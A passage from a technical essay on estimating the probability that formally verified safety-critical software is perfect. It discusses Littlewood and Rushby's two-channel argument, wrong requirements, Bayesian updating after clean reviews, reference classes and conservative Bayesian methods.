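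Showing that by testing would take about 114,000 years, so aviation guidelines instead prescribe activities such as tracing requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. As of 2009, software that could cause a catastrophe had to meet 66 objectives. Software one level down, where the target allows roughly a hundred times more failures, had to meet 65. It is hard to see why one more objective should make software a hundred times less likely to fail. The best argument for trying to estimate a probability is that approval already depends on one, and at present nobody can check the reasoning behind it.

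### Probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, proposed a link between such activities and a probability. Most of the checking aims at software with no faults, so an assessor could estimate the probability that it has succeeded. Littlewood calls software perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. Software that meets its specification is perfect only if its requirements are also right.

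Suppose the software faces a randomly chosen demand, which is an occasion when it has to act. Its probability of failing is

$$\Pr(\text{fails}) = \Pr(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\Pr(\text{perfect}) + \Pr(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\Pr(\text{imperfect})$$

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. Imperfect software fails with a probability of at most 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{fails}) \leq \Pr(\text{imperfect})$$

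The same limit applies to a whole lifetime of demands. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows why this is useful. If 400 airliners of one type each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, they make 3.6 million flights in total. Software with a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on each flight has a 30% chance of failing at least once over those flights. If the software has a 90% chance of being perfect, its chance of failing at all is at most 10%.

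Any given program is either perfect or not, so it isn't obvious what "a 90% chance" of perfection means. Rushby imagines all the programs that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written to solve the same problem. The probability of perfection is the chance that a program picked at random from this population is perfect. It is lower for harder problems and higher for better methods. Nobody can examine an imaginary population, so an assessor's number is a degree of belief about it.

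Even a modest probability of perfection can help when a system has a simple backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have at most a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing on a demand. The other is much simpler and might be perfect.

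A situation that defeats one system may well be difficult for the other, so their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. But whether the simple system is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the chance that both systems fail is at most the main system's failure probability multiplied by the simple system's probability of imperfection, if both of those numbers are known. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance that both systems fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

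### Rushby's hazards and the place of wrong requirements

In 2009 Rushby asked how an assessor might arrive at a probability of imperfection for formally verified software. He listed these hazards:

- The requirements or the assumptions about the environment are wrong.
- The formal statements contradict each other, in which case it becomes possible to prove anything.
- The formal statements are consistent but don't say what their authors meant.
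- The verification has gaps, for example between a verified design and the code that runs.
- The proof tool accepts a false theorem.

Engineers can rule out contradictions by constructing an example that satisfies all the formal statements at once. For the last three hazards, Rushby suggests dividing a total probability of about 1 in 10,000. He thinks an assessor could justify about 1 in 10,000 for statements that don't say what their authors meant, a similar figure for gaps, and 1 in 100,000 or less for the tool. These add up to about twice the total, but he means them only as orders of magnitude.

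To justify the figure for formal statements, Rushby recommends "challenging" them. Engineers should try to prove things that ought to follow from a specification, look for counterexamples to things that ought not to, and run the specification on examples if possible. This is good advice, and a test like the one that exposes the faulty sorting specification is one such challenge. But Rushby based the weightings on his own experience, not on a count of how many challenged specifications still turned out to be wrong.

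The 1 in 10,000 includes no allowance for wrong requirements, although Rushby says they seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. One of his reasons for leaving them out is that they are not specific to formal methods. That justifies ignoring them when comparing a proof with testing, since they affect both, but not when estimating a probability of perfection, which by definition depends on the requirements being right. If the requirements had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the total chance of imperfection would be about 1.02%, of which Rushby's three hazards would contribute only 0.02%.

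His other reason is that a small safety monitor takes its requirements from the safety case for the whole system, so he treats errors in them as a matter for the safety case. But those requirements can be wrong, and Littlewood and Rushby's paper has an example. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

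Littlewood and Rushby do include wrong requirements in their 2012 calculation. They add a term *C* for the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement:

$$\Pr(\text{system fails}) \leq C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

Here *P<sub>A</sub>* is the probability that the complex channel fails and *P<sub>B</sub>* is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, both assuming no common faults. With *C* at 1 in 100,000, *P<sub>A</sub>* at 1 in 1,000 and *P<sub>B</sub>* at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that explains the method, shows that reducing *P<sub>B</sub>* to 1 in 1,000 lowers the limit to about 1.1 in 100,000. No improvement to either channel can bring the limit below *C*.

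The value of *C* therefore matters more than anything a proof could contribute, and it doesn't come from data. Littlewood and Rushby borrowed it from British nuclear practice, in which assessors may not claim a probability of common faults below 1 in 100,000. That rule guards against optimism, but it isn't evidence that only 1 in 100,000 systems has wrong requirements. They note the lack of experience with probabilities of imperfection and write that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

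### An estimate in three steps

Counts from verified systems could replace some of this judgement. To estimate the probability that a newly verified controller has a wrong property that will matter in service, an engineer needs to know how often such properties are wrong before review, how often review misses the fault, and how often a missed fault matters.

A starting prevalence of 30% is defensible. Fonseca's team examined three verified systems and found that expert readers had overlooked a gap in one of them. Amaral's team found weak specifications in 21% of a random sample of files. If their method catches 70% of such files, the true figure is about 30%.

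Now suppose somebody reviews the property, or runs mutation testing on it, and finds nothing wrong. Assume that the check catches 70% of wrong properties and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have a wrong property, and the check would miss 90 of them. The other 700 would all pass. So 790 systems would get a clean result, and 90 of those, or 11%, would still have a wrong property. If *p* is the starting prevalence and *c* is the catch rate, the probability after a clean result is

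$$p' = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

| Starting prevalence | Check catches 50% | Check catches 70% | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 31% | 13% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 47% |

The probability that the proven property is wrong depends heavily on the starting prevalence, for which the data are poor. The 95% interval for one system out of three runs from 1% to 91%. If review catches 70% of wrong properties, a clean review would leave a probability of 0.3% at the low end and 75% at the high end.

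There is more data on catch rates:

- GPT-5.3-Codex rejected 142 of its own 191 wrong specifications when Agarwal's team asked it to judge them, a catch rate of 74%.
- Requirements reviews at Bosch found 509 of the 588 defects that anyone ever reported, or 87%. The true rate must be lower if some defects remain undiscovered.
- The students whose problem reports Bell and Thayer analysed found 32 problems in a document that had over 50 by the instructor's estimate, so they caught at most 64%.
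- DafnyCert's search, which relies on mutation, found 92% of the specifications in small programs that Silva's team eventually showed to be weak.

So 70% is a reasonable guess for faults that someone could notice by comparing a specification with a written description or the program, but it is probably too high for requirements that nobody has thought of. The Bosch and student figures are also rates per fault, and a property with several faults is less likely to pass a review than a property with one.

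The calculation applies only if the check finds nothing. If reviewers find ten faults, the authors may have been careless, and more faults may remain even after the engineers correct all ten.

The last step uses 12 of the specification faults described earlier: the two that Fonseca's team found, the five that Goldweber's automatic check led to, and the five in Amaral's sample. As far as the researchers could tell, none of them put users of the software at risk. If each such fault had the same independent chance of causing harm, that chance could still be as high as 22% (the upper 95% limit). Multiplying 11% by 22% gives about 2.5%. The flaw that Notional Finance's proof missed allowed double spending, so the true chance of harm isn't zero.

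But the faults in those 12 cases were mostly harmless because the programs did more than their specifications required. A wrong requirement usually gives no such protection, because programmers write the code to meet it. At Warsaw, for example, the A320's braking software correctly followed faulty rules. It is safer to assume that a wrong requirement will matter at some point in a long service life, which leaves the estimate at 11%. Even that figure is based on how common specification faults are, because none of the studies measured how often verified safety-critical systems have wrong requirements.

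### How many systems a small probability needs

Both 2.5% and 11% are far above the 1 in 10,000 that Rushby considers achievable for formal statements. Better data might bring the estimate down, but it would take a lot of data. Suppose researchers examine *n* comparable systems and find no wrong properties. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

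$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Systems examined, none with a wrong property | Upper 95% limit on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Fonseca's and Goldweber's teams examined nine verified systems between them. CompCert, the Amazon library and the few others mentioned earlier bring the total to about a dozen. Seven of the nine had a gap or a specification bug. Even if none had, the prevalence could have been as high as 28%. Wang and Yuan's team reviewed 300 finished problems, but these were programming exercises, and nine of the specifications were wrong. If none had been wrong, 300 would have been just enough to support a claim of 1 in 100.

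The table also assumes that researchers find every wrong property. If they catch only 70%, they need about 430 clean systems for a claim of 1 in 100 and about 43,000 for 1 in 10,000. Fonseca's team examined three systems in eight months, and at that rate 300 systems would take 67 years. Goldweber's team used methods that take hours or days for each bug, so examining a few hundred systems may be feasible. It would be much harder to find tens of thousands of comparable systems, let alone examine them.

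Experience in service could support smaller probabilities, because it tests directly whether faults matter. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the record of software approved at the higher aviation levels supports its use where the target is one failure in a billion hours. This is reasonable for airliners, which have flown an enormous number of hours. But that record reflects one industry's whole process, including its reviews, flight tests and accident investigations, so a proof alone doesn't make it evidence for a new kind of verified system.

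### The choice of comparable systems

Any base rate needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases it comes from. A verified braking controller belongs to the classes of verified software, braking systems, and its manufacturer's products. Each class could have a different rate of wrong properties, and there is no agreed way to choose among them.

In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini suggested approaching this problem by asking how many similar programs a company had produced and how many of those seemed free of defects. They thought there would usually be too few programs, and too weak a case for calling them similar, to support a high probability of perfection. For formal proofs, they wanted to know how often similar methods had missed defects in similar problems. They saw no special statistical difficulty in this, but nobody was collecting the data.

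The objection is sound, but it still applies when an assessor avoids base rates. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) describes an assessor who is 99% confident that a specification is correct. That figure is only an illustration, but real assessors have to choose some number, and a record of 300 comparable specifications with no faults would justify about 99%. An assessor who has no such record is also relying on a reference class, but hasn't stated which one.

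A sensible response is to choose several reference classes before looking at their results, then estimate the probability from each. If a regulator would accept at most a 2% chance of a wrong property, and every plausible class gives more than 5%, the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. If some classes give 1% and others 10%, base rates can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

### Unequal searches and research prototypes

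Researchers have searched some systems far harder than others, so a low rate may just mean that nobody looked carefully. Researchers can correct for this if they know the catch rate, as with Amaral's 21%. They could measure it by planting faults in sound specifications and counting how many a colleague finds. The result would probably be too high, since planted faults tend to be simpler than accidental ones.

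Another objection is that a prior from research prototypes may be irrelevant to an aircraft or a pacemaker. The developer's own record would be a better basis. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) work out how to learn from earlier systems that the same process produced for similar problems. This is hard because long use without failure doesn't prove that a system was perfect.

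Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, gives a simplified example in which every imperfect system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. An assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of a process's products are perfect. The doubt falls to 2.1% after ten earlier systems each handle 10,000 demands without failing. A hundred times as many failure-free demands on the same ten systems would barely lower it further. Fifty systems with 10,000 failure-free demands each would lower it to 0.05%, though Zhao doubts that a company would have that many similar products.

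### Reviewers who share the authors' misunderstanding

If seven independent reviews each catch 70% of wrong properties and all find nothing wrong, a starting prevalence of 30% falls to just under 1 in 10,000 by the formula for a clean review. That looks like an easy way to reach Rushby's figure.

But reviewers of the same system are rarely independent. They read the same documents, have similar training and often ask the same experts. Suppose 5% of wrong properties contain a misunderstanding that every available reviewer shares. Of 1,000 systems, 300 have a wrong property, and 15 of those will pass any number of reviews. The 700 sound systems also pass, so the probability that a reviewed system has a wrong property cannot fall below 15 in 715, or 2.1%, however many people review it.

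Testing can have the same weakness. Testers need an oracle, a way of telling whether each result is right, and they often derive it from the specification. In Rushby's 2007 example, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, but only a 2% chance if it is not. Rushby also reports a finding by Littlewood and David Wright that when harder or more numerous tests reveal no failures, an assessor may become less sure of the oracle instead of more confident in the software. This problem goes away if the proof supports a claim that the software is perfect, but that claim also depends on the specification being correct.

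The best remedy is to choose reviewers who are likely to misunderstand different things. A pilot might have known that a stalled aircraft can roll faster than 40 degrees per second, even if none of the software engineers did. Trials in realistic conditions also help, because people can see that an aircraft has run off the runway without consulting the specification. It is still hard to quantify how independent two reviewers are, and the estimate is very sensitive to that number. If reviewers share 20% of the misunderstandings instead of 5%, the lower limit rises from 2.1% to 7.9%.

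### Conservative Bayesian methods

The calculation for a clean review is a simple use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A full analysis needs more than one starting number. An assessor would have to say how likely every possible failure rate is and how beliefs about different parts of the system depend on each other, which few people can do honestly.

With conservative Bayesian methods, an assessor states only a few beliefs, and the result is the worst that any complete set of beliefs consistent with them would give. In one of Zhao's examples, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is perfect and a 1% chance that it fails on more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The assessor has no view on how to spread the other 49% across lower, nonzero failure rates. In the worst case, all of it belongs to rates so close to zero that no test would reveal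 them. Successful tests can then rule out only the 1%, so confidence in perfection can never rise above 50/99, or about 50.5%.

Zhao acknowledges that this is too pessimistic to be useful, and so excludes sets of beliefs that no reasonable assessor would hold, such as one in which an imperfect program probably either fails almost every time or almost never fails. With such restrictions, 100,000 successful demands raise the 50% to 96%. Most of the improvement comes from the restrictions, so a regulator would have to agree to them first.

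Other versions remove different assumptions. Littlewood and Rushby describe one for two-channel systems that doesn't require the assessor to say how beliefs about the two channels are related. If the assessor is 95% confident that the complex channel fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple one has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the whole system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative limits for software that has passed all its tests, without assuming that the tests were independent.

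Zhao also applies probability to the proof itself, which comes closest to asking whether a proven property is wrong. The result depends on how often the program and its specification share a fault. In a hypothetical 1,000 projects with a flawless proof tool, 600 programs are perfect, but 100 of those fail the proof because their specifications are too strong. The other 400 programs are imperfect, and for 50 of them the specification allows the program's mistakes. The proof therefore succeeds in 550 projects. In 50 of those, or 9%, the proven property is wrong, because the program satisfies it and can still fail its users.

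Before the proof, the program had a 40% chance of being imperfect, so the proof has helped a great deal. It would help less if shared faults were more common. If there were more than 333 of them instead of 50, a successful proof would be a reason to trust the program less.

The contest programs that Wang and Chen's team studied give a rough idea of the real rates. When language models wrote the specifications, the proof succeeded for 7% of attempts on wrong programs and about 20% of correct ones. At those rates, the 1,000 projects would produce about 120 proofs of correct programs and 28 of wrong ones, so 19% of the successful proofs would be misleading.

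Conservative methods can't supply these rates, because they still need a starting probability that the program is perfect and an estimate of how often it shares a fault with its specification. Zhao thinks it is still too difficult for assessors to put numbers on the possible faults in a specification. Developers could start collecting the data by recording every property they prove, who reviewed it and how, and whether anyone later found it wrong.
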